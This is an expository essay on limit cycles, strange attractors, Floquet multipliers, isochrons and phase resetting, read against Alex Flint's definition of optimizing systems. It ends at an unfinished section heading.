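# Limit cycles and strange attractors as targets of optimization

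## Optimizing systems and the kinds of attractor

Limit cycles and strange attractors are patterns of motion that a system approaches from many different starting points and then continues without coming to rest. If the pendulum of a clock starts with a somewhat wider or narrower swing than usual, it gradually returns to its usual swing. A person who trips on a kerb takes a few odd steps and then walks on with much the same stride as before. Aalto University's *Nonlinear dynamics & chaos*, a set of lecture slides, gives the heartbeat, the firing of pacemaker neurons and the daily rhythm of body temperature as further examples. Dynamical systems theory describes such motion mathematically. It studies systems whose present state determines, by a fixed rule, what they do next.

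The clock and the walker each converge on something and keep moving once they reach it. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system, roughly, as one that heads from many starting points toward a small set of outcomes and keeps heading there when something disturbs it. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies, and so does a crew building a house, but both of those processes finish. Whether a process that never finishes can also qualify depends on what it means to approach a set of states, which dynamical systems theory defines exactly.

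### States, trajectories and attractors

The state of a system is everything needed to work out what it does next. For a pendulum, that is two numbers, the angle and the speed. The angle alone is not enough, because a stopped pendulum hangs straight down and a swinging one passes through that same angle twice in every period. The state space is the set of all states the system could be in, which for the pendulum is a surface with one point for each pair of angle and speed. As the system changes over time, its state traces a path through this space, called a trajectory. *Position* (Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) explains that two trajectories never cross, because at a crossing the rule governing the system would have to prescribe two different continuations of one state. A trajectory that returns to a state it has already visited must therefore repeat itself from then on, forming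 a closed loop.

An attractor here is a bounded set of states with three properties: a trajectory inside it stays inside, every trajectory that starts close enough approaches it, and no smaller part of the set has both of these properties. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system approaches it. In the formal definition that Durstewitz and colleagues give, the system approaches an attractor when the distance from its current state to the nearest point of the set shrinks to zero, although the state itself may keep moving.

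Without the third property, one could lump several destinations together as a single attractor. Stony Brook University's *Attraction and Repulsion* gives the example of a rule that replaces a number x by x²(3 − 2x) at every step. The whole interval from 0 to 1 attracts everything near it, but every starting point in the neighbourhood except ½ ends up at 0 or at 1, so the interval is a poor description of where the system goes.

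Milnor (2006) warns in *Attractor* that definitions vary, and adds that the word implies no attractive force. His own 1985 definition requires only that a randomly chosen starting state have a positive probability of converging to the attractor. The stricter definition is safer for questions about disturbance, because some systems have two attractors whose basins are so finely mixed that every region of state space, however small, contains starting points for both. The slightest disturbance can then change which attractor the system reaches, so it would be odd to say that the system holds to either one.

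### Three kinds of attractor

The simplest kind is a fixed point, a single state that the system does not leave. A pendulum with friction has one. Rothman (2022), in *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics*, shows that friction drains its energy at a rate proportional to the square of its speed, so the trajectory spirals in toward hanging at rest. (Balancing upright is also a fixed point, but the slightest push sends the pendulum away from it, so it attracts nothing.)

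Next comes the limit cycle, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Limit cycle* defines as an isolated closed trajectory. Isolated means that no other closed trajectory lies arbitrarily close by. Some limit cycles repel their neighbours; the ones that matter here attract. Milnor gives an example in the plane that is simple enough to follow by hand. In terms of the distance r from the origin and the angle θ, his equation becomes

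dr/dt = r(1 − r²),  dθ/dt = 2.

The first expression is negative outside the circle r = 1, so the distance from the origin shrinks there, and positive inside the circle, so the distance grows. Every starting point except the origin therefore converges to the circle, and the state never comes to rest because the second equation keeps it moving around at a constant rate.

The Exploratorium's *Chaotic Attractor* explains that a system pushed off a chaotic attractor returns to it, but two nearby states on the attractor separate exponentially fast. Trajectories on the attractor never form closed loops. Chaotic attractors often have fractal geometry, with fine structure at every magnification, and attractors with this geometry are called strange attractors.

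Durstewitz and colleagues distinguish the three kinds of attractor by the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate. It is negative for an attracting fixed point, zero for an attracting limit cycle and positive for a chaotic attractor. The three also differ in dimension. A fixed point has dimension zero and a limit cycle has dimension one, while strange attractors often have a dimension that is not a whole number, as Wolfram notes in *Attractors in systems based on numbers*. There are other kinds of attractor too. For example, a motion that combines two rhythms with no common period can wind round a doughnut-shaped surface forever without repeating.

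### Flint's definition, clause by clause

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. He looks at whole physical systems and doesn't assume a separate agent that does the optimizing, so a construction crew, its bricks and the building site count as one system.

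The first requirement is a broad basin. Flint's lead example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It computes the slope of an error function, (x² − 2)², takes a small step downhill and repeats. If the current estimate is overwritten while the program runs, the next steps carry it back toward the answer. Flint gives the basin as every number the variable can hold, but the basin is smaller for the code he prints. A negative estimate descends to minus the square root of two, an estimate of exactly zero stops the program because the slope there is zero, and with his step size of 0.001, any estimate larger than about 22.4 in magnitude overshoots further at each step. These exceptions are consistent with his definition, since he says that every basin has an outer rim, but they show that the basin has to be worked out case by case.

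The target set must also be small compared with the basin. This rules out a bottle cap, an example from Daniel Filan that is a problem for some other definitions. The cap keeps water molecules inside the bottle, but a molecule placed outside does not come back, so the target and the basin are the same set. Flint does not specify how small the target must be, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier measure scores an outcome by how improbable it was.

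An optimizing system must also return to the same target after a disturbance. A billiard table fails this condition, since moving one ball mid-game changes where all of them come to rest. A reviewer commenting on Flint's essay objected that the condition is redundant, because a system that is still inside the basin after a disturbance must converge anyway. The objection is mathematically correct, provided the state includes everything a disturbance could alter. The condition then amounts to asking how far, and in which directions, one can push the state before it leaves the basin.

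Flint calls the answer to that question robustness, the first of three measures by which he compares optimizing systems. A self-driving car recovers when someone shifts it along the road, but not when someone scrambles the code in its computer. His second measure, duality, is how well one can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. This is easy for a robot moving a vase and impossible for a tree growing to its full size. The third, retargetability, is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target and leave it equally good at optimizing. Altering a few memory cells is enough to do this to the robot, while no comparably small change makes a ball roll to a different valley floor.

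### A target set need not be a resting place

Flint's definition requires a system to get closer to its target set, but not to settle on one member of it. He equates the target set with what dynamical systems theory calls an attractor, and describes a limit cycle as a system that ends up looping through states that all belong to the target set. Nearly all of his worked examples come to a halt or something like one, but only his phrase "towards one of a set of configurations" could suggest that a system must.

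The two vocabularies match only approximately. Flint allows a valley with several low points to count as one system with several targets, and a disturbance may move the ball from one to another. Each low point is an attractor, so his target set can contain several attractors. The difference matters when, for example, a disturbance switches a system between two rhythms. The system has kept its target only if the target set, as defined beforehand, includes both rhythms.

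Flint defines optimizing systems as physically closed, but a clock sealed in a closed box eventually runs down, so strictly its long-run state is a stopped clock. He recognizes the general problem, since a house sealed in with its builders would eventually decay too, and suggests either assuming an outside source of power or considering behaviour only up to some finite time. Systems that settle to rest can often do without either fix, but a real oscillator with friction always needs one, because something has to replace the energy it loses on each cycle.

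### The satellite

Flint's essay uses a satellite orbiting the Earth in two incompatible ways. It first presents the satellite as an example of a system that does not optimize, because the satellite has no tendency to return to its old orbit if its position or velocity is changed. Later, in the remarks on dynamical systems, the essay uses an orbiting satellite to illustrate a limit cycle, and therefore a target set.

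The first verdict is correct, as a small calculation shows. A satellite on a circular orbit 400 km up moves at about 7.67 km per second. If a forward push adds one metre per second, then under gravity alone the satellite moves onto an ellipse whose far side is about 3.5 km higher than the old circle, and each revolution takes about 2.2 seconds longer. Neither difference shrinks afterwards, so the satellite trails where it would have been by about 17 km after one revolution and about 170 km after ten. *Keplerian orbits through the Conley-Zehnder index* (2019) proves the general result that a Keplerian ellipse is "spectrally stable" but not "linearly stable", meaning that small deviations do not grow exponentially, but some grow in proportion to the time elapsed.

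The underlying reason is that the closed orbits come in a continuous family. Let u be one divided by the satellite's distance from the Earth's centre, and follow u as the satellite's angle around the Earth increases, instead of following it in time. Newton's law of gravity then becomes

u″ + u = q,

where q is a constant fixed by the angular momentum. The constant solution u = q is a circular orbit. Around it, in the plane of u and its rate of change, lie closed curves, one inside another, and each represents an ellipse. *Deterministic and Random Perturbations of the Kepler Problem* (2022) analyses a perturbed version of this equation and finds the same picture, a single fixed point of the type called a centre, with closed orbits around it. Between any two of these curves there is always a third. A push moves the satellite from one curve to another, and may change q as well, and the new curve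 is as good a home as the old one.

Lecture notes from the University of Warwick make the same point about linear systems in general, which can have closed orbits but not isolated ones, because the orbits fill the plane. Rothman gives the algebraic reason in another lecture of his course. If an oscillation solves a linear equation of this sort, the same oscillation at twice or half the size solves it too, so the equation doesn't determine the size. The Warwick notes contrast this with the van der Pol oscillator, an equation that goes back to early radio circuits. It has a friction term, absent for a satellite under gravity alone, that takes energy out of large swings and adds it to small ones. For each positive value of the friction parameter, gain and loss balance over a full period at only one size of swing, and the motion converges to it.

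A more general argument rules out attracting orbits in all frictionless systems. Rothman shows that, without friction, a small cloud of starting states may stretch and bend as each state follows its trajectory, but the cloud's volume in state space never changes. An attracting orbit would have to draw a whole cloud onto a single curve, which has no volume. A search among the satellite's orbits therefore cannot find one that attracts.

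Enlarging the target to include every closed orbit would not save the second verdict. A satellite would still be in that set after a modest push, but it was already in it before the push, and so was almost every nearby state it might start from. The bottle cap example has the same problem. Friction alone does not help either, because thin air at low altitude takes energy from the satellite and brings it down without restoring any earlier orbit. A satellite combined with thrusters and a controller that steers it back to an assigned path does have a target orbit for as long as the fuel lasts, but Flint's example has no thrusters.

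### Four questions for each case

The satellite shows that going round and round is weak evidence of a target. Four questions separate it from systems such as the clock:

- What is the target set?
- How large is it compared with the basin?
- Which disturbances does the system undo?
- Which disturbances leave a lasting difference?

In Milnor's circular flow, the target set is the circle, which has zero area, and its basin is the entire plane except the origin. The flow undoes any push inward or outward, unless the push lands the state exactly on the origin. It does not undo a push along the circle, because every state turns at the same rate, so a state moved a quarter turn ahead stays a quarter turn ahead. The satellite has no comparable target set, because its motion singles out only the orbit it is already on, and the next push will move it to a different one.

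## How a periodic orbit attracts nearby motion

In Milnor's circular flow, a push along the circle shifts the motion permanently. That alone means the motion isn't attracting in the usual mathematical sense, so a limit cycle needs a different definition of stability.

### Stability of a motion and stability of an orbit

The usual definition of stability, named after Aleksandr Lyapunov, compares two copies of a system at the same moment. In *Tools for Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (Shiriaev, 2018), a motion is stable if a second copy stays within any chosen distance of it for all time, provided the copy starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if the distance also shrinks to zero.

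Periodic motion can never be asymptotically stable, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Orbit stability* notes. If two copies of the system start at different points of the same closed orbit, both return to their starting points after one period, so the distance between them returns to its starting value and cannot shrink to zero. On a circle of radius 1 traversed at a constant rate, two copies a quarter turn apart stay about 1.41 apart, and two that start only 0.001 apart stay 0.001 apart.

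Mathematicians judge the stability of a periodic orbit by the distance from a state to the nearest point of the orbit, as in the definition of an attractor. A state on the orbit has distance zero, even if it is a quarter turn ahead of the state it is compared with. An orbit is orbitally stable if, for any chosen distance, every trajectory that starts close enough to the orbit stays within that distance of it. It is asymptotically orbitally stable if the distance from nearby trajectories to the orbit also shrinks to zero.

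The satellite shows that orbital stability alone is a weak property. Its circular orbit is orbitally stable because a small push moves the satellite only to a nearby ellipse. But the orbit is not asymptotically orbitally stable, because the satellite never returns to it. The motion is not even Lyapunov stable, because the satellite falls further and further behind where it would have been without the push.

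### The Poincaré map

To test whether an orbit attracts, one can look at the state once per turn, when the trajectory crosses a small surface through a point on the orbit. The surface is angled so that trajectories cross it instead of running along it. In the plane, a short line is enough. A trajectory that starts on the surface near the orbit goes around once and crosses the surface again in the same direction. The Poincaré map takes each crossing to the next.

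The orbit crosses at the same place every time, so it appears as a fixed point of the map. If applying the map repeatedly brings nearby crossings to that point, the orbit attracts nearby motion. Perlee (2026), in *Local Stability of Periodic Orbits in Rn, n > 2*, proves that the map is well defined near any periodic orbit of a smooth system. The proof uses the fact that the velocity is never zero on such an orbit. A nearby trajectory must therefore also return to the surface, after a time that varies smoothly with its starting point.

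That return time may be slightly longer or shorter than the orbit's period, but the map does not include this difference. Its fixed point can therefore be asymptotically stable even though the motion itself cannot be.

### Floquet multipliers

Near the orbit, the Poincaré map is approximately linear. In the plane, the deviation from the orbit is a single number, and each turn multiplies it by about the same factor. In higher dimensions there are several factors, one for each independent direction on the surface.

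The Floquet multipliers are these factors together with one more. If a state on the orbit is displaced slightly in any direction, and the original and the displaced copy both run for exactly one period, a matrix maps the initial displacement between them to the final one. The multipliers are the eigenvalues of this matrix, so an n-dimensional system has n of them.

One multiplier always equals 1, because a copy displaced along the orbit is slightly ahead in time, and one period later it is ahead by the same amount. Moehlis (2006) explains in *Periodic orbit* that the other n − 1 multipliers are the factors of the Poincaré map. Perlee shows that they do not depend on where one places the surface.

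Over k turns, a multiplier m multiplies the deviation in its direction by mᵏ, which shrinks to zero only if the absolute value of m is below 1. If m is negative, successive crossings alternate between opposite sides of the orbit, and if it is complex, they spiral around the fixed point. The orbit therefore attracts nearby motion exponentially exactly when every multiplier except the one along the orbit lies inside the unit circle of the complex plane. The Andronov–Witt theorem guarantees asymptotic orbital stability under this condition. If any multiplier lies outside the circle, the orbit is unstable.

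The same condition settles what happens to the timing. Perlee's proof adds up the differences between each return time and the orbit's period. Those differences shrink geometrically from turn to turn, so their sum is finite, and the trajectory ends up in step with one particular motion on the cycle. It generally arrives early or late compared with the motion it would have followed without the push, but the discrepancy stops growing. (States that end up in step with one another form sets called isochrons.)

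### A cycle worked out by hand

The example that Moehlis works through is Milnor's circular flow at half the turning speed:

dr/dt = r(1 − r²),  dθ/dt = 1.

To solve it, let s = 1/r². The first equation then becomes ds/dt = −2(s − 1), so the difference between s and 1 decays as e^(−2t). Converting back to r, with r₀ as the starting distance from the origin, gives

r(t) = [1 + (1/r₀² − 1)e^(−2t)]^(−1/2).

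One turn takes a time of 2π. Setting t = 2π in the solution therefore gives the Poincaré map on any straight line running outward from the origin:

g(r) = [1 + (1/r² − 1)e^(−4π)]^(−1/2).

The slope of the return map at r = 1 is one multiplier, e^(−4π), or about 3.5 in a million. The other multiplier, for displacements along the circle, is 1. Dividing the logarithm of each multiplier by the period gives the Lyapunov exponents, −2 and 0. The larger exponent is zero, which Durstewitz and colleagues give as the mark of a limit cycle.

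A trajectory that starts at r = 0.1 is within 0.02 per cent of the circle after one turn. Its deviation is then about 55 times what the multiplier predicts, because the multiplier describes only small deviations and this one starts at 0.9. The prediction is accurate on the second turn, and the deviation falls below one part in a billion.

The basin is again every point except the origin, though a state that starts very close to the origin takes longer to approach the circle. If it starts one millionth away, its distance from the origin is still only about 0.28 after two turns, but by the end of the third turn it is within 0.003 per cent of the circle.

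Moehlis also multiplies the right-hand side of the radial equation by a constant α, which changes the multiplier to e^(−4πα). If α is negative, the circle repels nearby motion. For every positive α, the circle and its basin are the same, but a smaller α makes recovery slower. At α = 0.01 the multiplier is about 0.88, and a small deviation takes five or six turns to halve. Flint's definition has no minimum speed, so the slow system qualifies as an optimizing system just as the fast one does.

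### The frictionless case

At α = 0 the radial equation becomes dr/dt = 0, so every circle around the origin is a closed orbit. This is a frictionless oscillator. In Shiriaev's version, all solutions have the same period, and the sum of the squares of the two variables stays constant. Every state returns to its starting point after one period, so the Poincaré map leaves every point in place and every multiplier is 1. An outward push therefore persists, as a push along the orbit does.

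All the multipliers of the satellite's orbit also equal 1, even though the satellite's lag grows steadily, because multipliers measure only exponential growth or decay.

For the same reason, calculations that keep only the linear terms can miss slow attraction. Shiriaev gives the system

dx/dt = −y − x(x² + y²),  dy/dt = x − y(x² + y²).

Near the origin, the system's linear approximation is the frictionless oscillator, whose orbits are all closed. The full system has no periodic motion, because the distance ρ from the origin obeys dρ/dt = −ρ³ and every trajectory spirals inward. Starting from ρ = 0.1, the distance takes about 24 turns to halve. Similarly, when a cycle's multiplier across the orbit is exactly 1, the linear approximation cannot determine whether nearby trajectories approach the cycle, and the higher-order terms are needed.

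### Finding a cycle without solving the equations

Unlike the circular example, most nonlinear equations have no solution that one can write down. In the plane, the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem can still prove that a cycle exists. According to *The Poincaré–Bendixson Theorem* (Ciesielski, 2012), Henri Poincaré published the first version in 1885, and Ivar Bendixson proved it under much weaker assumptions in 1901. By the theorem, if a trajectory stays in a bounded part of the plane and does not keep coming arbitrarily close to a fixed point, it either is a closed orbit or spirals toward a limit cycle.

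To apply the theorem, one looks for a ring-shaped region that trajectories never leave and that contains no fixed point. Ciesielski's example is the equation

x″ − x′(1 − 3x² − 2x′²) + x = 0.

The term adds energy to small swings, where the expression in brackets is positive, and removes energy from large swings, where it is negative. In the plane of x and x′, no trajectory leaves the ring between the radii 0.5 and about 0.71. The only fixed point is the origin, which lies outside the ring, so the ring contains a closed orbit. Ciesielski notes that this orbit is a limit cycle.

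The proof depends on the facts that trajectories cannot cross and that a closed curve in the plane separates an inside from an outside. If a trajectory crosses a short line twice in the same direction, the stretch of trajectory between the crossings and the piece of line between them form a closed curve that the trajectory cannot cross again. Later crossings therefore all advance in one direction along the line, and in a bounded region they accumulate at a point on the closed orbit.

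The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Poincaré-Bendixson theory* adds that the theorem also holds on a sphere and on a cylinder. It fails on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where a trajectory can wind forever without closing. It also fails in three-dimensional space, because a trajectory can pass over or under its earlier path. Trajectories on a chaotic attractor of a continuous flow must be able to do this, so such attractors do not occur in the plane.

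The theorem leaves open how many cycles there are. Bendixson himself gave an example with infinitely many, which Ciesielski reproduces:

dr/dt = r² sin(π/r),  dθ/dt = 1.

The circles of radius 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are closed orbits. The sign of the sine between them shows that those at 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on attract and the others repel. The basin of the circle at 1/2 is the ring between 1/3 and 1. A push inward past 1/3 sends the state to a smaller cycle, and a push outward past 1 makes its radius grow without limit. Even for polynomial equations, which exclude Bendixson's example, finding the largest possible number of limit cycles is part of an unsolved problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900.

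Bendixson's work also implies that no limit cycle in the plane can attract every starting state. Any closed orbit in the plane surrounds at least one fixed point, and a state that starts on a fixed point stays there.

### What decreases on the way to a cycle

Flint's square-root program lowers an error at every step until the error is practically zero. No function of the state can keep decreasing all the way around a periodic orbit, because the state returns to its starting point after one period and the function must then return to its original value. Gradient flows, in which the state always moves straight downhill on some function, therefore have no periodic orbits.

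Off the cycle, this obstacle disappears. In the circular example the distance to the cycle is |r − 1|, and the radial equation gives

d|r − 1|/dt = −r(1 + r)|r − 1|.

The distance falls everywhere except at the origin and on the circle itself, where it is already zero. For orbits of other shapes, the ordinary distance may rise for part of a turn even though it shrinks in the long run. Manchester (2010), in *Transverse Dynamics and Regions of Stability for Nonlinear Hybrid Limit Cycles*, allows for this by defining exponential orbital stability with the bound

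distance at time t ≤ K × (initial distance) × e^(−ct),

where K and c are positive constants. A K larger than 1 leaves room for a temporary rise.

Manchester then searches by computer for a better measure of deviation, called a Lyapunov function for the cycle. This function is zero on the orbit and positive elsewhere, and it decreases along trajectories at every nearby state off the orbit. It also helps to map the basin, which the multipliers cannot do because they describe only small deviations. If a bounded region is enclosed by one of the function's level surfaces, and the function decreases everywhere in the region except on the orbit, no trajectory can leave the region and all of it belongs to the basin.

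The choice of function determines how much of the basin one can confirm. In the circular example, (r² − 1)² falls along trajectories everywhere off the circle except at the origin, where it equals 1. Regions where it stays below a level less than 1 exclude the origin, but they all lie within r = √2. The function (ln r)² also falls along trajectories off the circle, and it grows without limit as r approaches zero or infinity. The regions where it stays below a given level are therefore rings that together cover the entire basin as the level increases.

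Researchers appear to disagree about whether limit cycles have Lyapunov functions. *Limit Cycle and Conserved Dynamics* reports that work on neural-network computing had concluded that they do not, but constructs one explicitly. The two positions use different definitions. One requires the function to fall strictly all along the cycle, which is impossible, while the other requires only that it never rise, so it can be constant on the cycle and fall elsewhere. *A puzzle on the existence of Lyapunov functions for Limit cycle system* (2019) uses the second definition and describes the cycle as a line of equal potential.

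Charles Conley proved a far more general result, which *A Conley-type decomposition of the strong chain recurrent set* (2017) states for every continuous flow on a compact space (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its boundary). A state is chain recurrent if one can return to it by following the flow for long stretches with arbitrarily small jumps between them. Every state on a periodic orbit is chain recurrent. Conley's theorem guarantees a function that is constant on each connected piece of the set of chain recurrent states and strictly decreases along the flow everywhere else.

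The theorem covers so many systems that the existence of a Lyapunov function in this broad sense is poor evidence of optimization. For example, the theorem applies to the frictionless oscillator confined to a disc, where all states are chain recurrent and form a single connected piece. The function therefore has the same value everywhere, and the motion minimizes nothing. The important difference with a limit cycle is that the function falls across the rest of the basin.

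Even then, the function does not determine how the state moves once it arrives. The circular flow is the sum of a rotation and a downhill motion on the surface

U = r⁴/4 − r²/2,

which has a hill at the origin and a circular trough at r = 1. The rotation moves the state along lines of equal height, so it changes neither U nor the rate at which U falls. Without the rotation, the state would slide straight to the nearest point of the trough and stop there. With it, the state reaches the same trough at the same rate and then keeps circling.

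## What a disturbance does to the timing of a cycle

An oscillator that recovers from a push usually runs early or late by a fixed amount from then on. Calculating that amount requires assigning a phase, or position along the cycle, to states that are not on the cycle.

### Asymptotic phase and isochrons

A state in the cycle's basin has the same asymptotic phase as a state on the cycle if the distance between them shrinks to zero as both evolve. An isochron is the set of all states that share an asymptotic phase. *Estimating Phase from Observed Trajectories Using the Temporal 1-Form* (2022) points out that no state can have two asymptotic phases, because two different points of the cycle never converge to each other.

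The theoretical biologist Arthur Winfree defined both terms in 1974, according to *Forward-time and backward-time isochrons, and their interactions*. He also asked whether isochrons always exist, and Guckenheimer's *Isochrons and Phaseless Sets* (1975) showed that they do if every factor of the cycle's Poincaré map has an absolute value below 1. Exactly one isochron then passes through each point of the cycle. It is a smooth surface that cuts across the cycle and has one dimension fewer than the state space, so in the plane it is a curve. Near the cycle, every return to an isochron takes exactly one period, whereas the return time to an ordinary Poincaré surface varies slightly with the starting point.

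Isochrons also fill the whole basin without overlapping. Every state in the basin eventually comes close to the cycle, where it lies on exactly one isochron, and running the system backward extends that isochron to the starting state.

The condition on the factors matters. Consider a cycle at r = 1 that attracts only slowly:

dr/dt = −(r − 1)³,  dθ/dt = 1 + (r − 1).

A state that starts slightly outside the circle approaches it, but turns slightly faster than a state on the circle. The excess speed decays so slowly that the total lead grows without limit. A state that starts at r = 1.1 gains a full turn in about 13 periods and keeps gaining, so its motion never converges to that of any point on the cycle. *Fully nonlinear oscillator noise analysis* (Demir, 2006) studies noise in an oscillator with no asymptotic phase. *Asymptotic phase and invariant foliations near periodic orbits* determines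 which periodic orbits have an asymptotic phase when the equations are analytic, meaning that power series describe them near every point.

### A cycle with shear

In the circular flows of the earlier sections, every state turns at the same rate, so the isochrons are straight lines running outward from the origin. A push straight outward then leaves the timing unchanged. In most oscillators the rate of turning depends on the size of the swing, a property called shear. The simplest example adds one term to the angular equation:

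dr/dt = r(1 − r²),  dθ/dt = 1 + b(1 − r²).

If b is positive, states outside the circle turn more slowly than the cycle and states inside it turn faster. Dividing the first equation by r shows that ln r changes at the rate 1 − r². The quantity

Φ = θ − b ln r

therefore increases at a rate of exactly 1 everywhere except at the origin, where it has no value. On the circle ln r is zero and Φ equals θ, so Φ is the asymptotic phase. Each isochron is a curve on which θ − b ln r is constant, which is a spiral unless b is zero.

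Suppose that b = 1 and a push moves the state from r = 1 to r = 2 without changing its angle. The asymptotic phase drops by ln 2, or 0.69 radians. If one turn represents 24 hours, this makes the oscillator 2.6 hours late. The state turns backward at first, because dθ/dt is −2 at r = 2. Half of the lag has built up after about 46 minutes, when r has fallen to 1.41. One period after the push, r is within about 1.3 millionths of 1, but the oscillator stays 2.6 hours late permanently. A push inward to r = 1/2 makes it 2.6 hours early.

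This example also has a natural measure of amplitude, ρ = 1 − 1/r², which is zero on the cycle. In terms of Φ and ρ the equations become

dΦ/dt = 1,  dρ/dt = −2ρ.

These two equations are exact throughout the basin, not just near the cycle. A disturbance can change both ρ and Φ. The change in ρ decays, but nothing in the first equation acts on the change in Φ.

Recent work makes the same separation for oscillators in general. *On the algebra of Koopman eigenfunctions and on some of their infinities* (2026) pairs isochrons with isostables. An isostable is a set of states that approach the cycle with the same transient behaviour, whatever their phase. In the example, the isostables are circles around the origin. *Inferring coupling strength and natural frequency distribution in coupled Stuart-Landau oscillators* (2026) uses both as coordinates to describe an oscillator under outside disturbance.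 It tests the method on the Stuart–Landau oscillator, the family that includes the example, and recovers the equations that polar coordinates give.

### Phase response curves

A phase response curve shows how far a given disturbance shifts an oscillator's phase, depending on the phase at which it arrives. To measure one, an experimenter applies the same disturbance at many points in the cycle, each time waiting for the oscillator to recover and recording how early or late it then runs.

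For very small pushes, the shift is proportional to the size of the push. This follows from the smoothness of the asymptotic phase, which near an attracting cycle of this kind is as smooth as the equations of motion, as *Winding number forces universal synchronisation* (2026) notes. In the example, a small push of size A in the direction θ = 0, from now on called a sideways push, changes the phase by about

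−A(sin θ + b cos θ).

Without shear, such a push at θ = 0 does not change the oscillator's timing, because it points straight outward. With shear (b = 1), the same push delays the oscillator. The two phases at which the push has no effect on timing move to 9 and 21 hours on the 24-hour scale, where it runs along an isochron.

*Phase Reduction of Limit Cycle Oscillators* (Gebrezabher, 2025) stresses that this proportional rule is accurate only for very small disturbances. The push from r = 1 to r = 2 has size 1, so the rule predicts a delay of 1 radian, but the true delay is 0.69 radians. For a push from r = 1 to r = 1.1, the rule predicts 0.1 radians and the true delay is 0.095.

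### Weak and strong resetting

Without shear, the effect of a sideways push of any size is easy to work out. A state on the circle at the phase "old" has the coordinates cos(old) and sin(old). The push adds A to the first coordinate, and because the isochrons are now straight lines from the origin, the new phase is simply the angle of the point where the state lands:

tan(new) = sin(old) / (cos(old) + A).

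The signs of the numerator and the denominator determine which of the two possible angles is right. Guevara and Glass (1982), in *Phase Locking, Period Doubling Bifurcations and Chaos in a Mathematical Model*, derived this formula for a simple model of a heart or nerve cell. Lee, Broderick and colleagues (2024), in *Phase response to arbitrary perturbations*, compared pushes of size 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in a similar model. On a 24-hour scale, the formula gives these new phases, in hours:

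| Phase before the push | Size 0.5 | Size 1 | Size 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 11 | 10.1 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 12 | none | 0 |
| 13 | 13.9 | 18.5 | 22.3 |
| 18 | 19.8 | 21 | 21.8 |

As the old phase runs through one full cycle, the new phase after a push of size 0.5 does too. This is called type 1, or weak, resetting. The push shifts the oscillator by at most two hours, delaying it in the first half of the cycle and advancing it in the second.

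A push of size 1.5 produces type 0, or strong, resetting. As the old phase runs through one full cycle, the new phase moves away from zero and returns without completing a cycle. All new phases lie within 2.8 hours of phase zero, so the push roughly synchronizes oscillators that had very different phases.

The difference is easiest to see by picturing the whole circle after the push has shifted it sideways. If the circle moves by less than 1, it still surrounds the origin and therefore crosses every isochron. If it moves by more than 1, it lies entirely to one side of the origin and misses some isochrons.

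### The phaseless point

The missing entry in the table is for a push of size 1 that arrives exactly halfway through the cycle. This push moves the state to the origin, a fixed point outside the cycle's basin of attraction, and the oscillation stops. The origin has no asymptotic phase, but states with every possible phase lie arbitrarily close to it. A state just to the right of the origin returns to the cycle at phase 0, and a state just to the left returns at phase 12 hours.

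Tiny differences in the disturbance therefore have large effects near the phaseless point. A push of size 1 leaves the oscillator at about 5:55 if it arrives ten minutes before the halfway point, and at about 18:05 if it arrives ten minutes after.

No smooth change to the model could remove the gap while keeping both types of resetting. Each time the old phase goes round once, the new phase goes round once for weak pushes and zero times for strong ones. If the new phase always existed and varied continuously with the size of the push, this count could not jump from one whole number to another, so the new phase must be undefined for some push of intermediate size. In *Patterns of phase compromise in biological cycles*, Winfree (1974) made a related argument about slime moulds fused at different stages of the cell cycle, whose joint phase cannot depend continuously on both original phases.

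The phaseless set can be larger than a single point. Guckenheimer's paper includes a proof, suggested by Morris Hirsch, that in ordinary n-dimensional space the edge of a limit cycle's basin has dimension at least n − 2. In three dimensions, the edge therefore has at least the dimension of a curve.

Guckenheimer also examined how isochrons behave near the edge of a basin, using an attracting cycle inside a larger, repelling one. If both cycles have the same period, the isochrons can run straight to the outer cycle, and a state near that edge has a well-determined phase. If the periods differ, the isochrons wind around infinitely often as they approach the outer cycle, so each one passes arbitrarily close to every point of the edge. Guckenheimer proved that this second pattern is typical for smooth systems on a closed surface such as a sphere.

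The spirals of the sheared example also wind around the origin infinitely many times, although when b = 1 each further turn is about 535 times closer to it. Stronger winding makes timing unpredictable over a wider region. Lee and colleagues pushed a state in every direction from a single point on the cycle. With straight isochrons, pushes smaller than 1 produce fewer than half of all phases, and pushes larger than 1 produce every phase. With the spirals in their model, pushes produce every phase once their size reaches about 0.84, and between about 0.92 and 1 at least four different directions produce each phase.

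### Orbit targets and timing targets

Which disturbances an oscillator corrects depends on how we define its target. Suppose first that the target is the set of states on the orbit. An attracting cycle then corrects every sufficiently small disturbance, because the distance to the orbit shrinks to zero. An oscillator that ends up 2.6 hours late has still reached its target, because the late state is also on the orbit.

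Suppose the target is to be at a particular point of the cycle at a particular time, as when a clock should show noon at noon. An isolated oscillator does not correct timing errors. Its governing rule does not depend on the time of day, so if a motion satisfies the rule, the same motion an hour later does too. This is also why one Floquet multiplier always equals 1.

Some pushes leave the timing unchanged. With b = 1, a push from r = 1 to r = 2 that also turns the state forward by 0.69 radians has no lasting effect. The push moves the state along its isochron, so it creates no timing error for the oscillator to correct. In the plane, such pushes lead only to points on a single curve, and a random disturbance has essentially no chance of landing exactly on it.

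Repeated disturbances therefore build up errors in an oscillator's timing but not in its distance from the orbit. If random disturbances shift the timing by about 5 minutes each day, independently of other days, the typical error grows with the square root of the number of days, reaching about 50 minutes after 100 days. The oscillator stays near the orbit because it removes most of each deviation before the next disturbance arrives.

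In Flint's terms, a timing target can be expressed as a set of states only if the state includes, besides the oscillator, something that keeps the correct time, such as a second clock. If the second clock has the same period as the oscillator and neither influences the other, every possible lag between them gives a closed orbit of the combined system, with other closed orbits arbitrarily close by. As with the satellite, any change in the lag is then permanent.

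### How an outside rhythm corrects the timing

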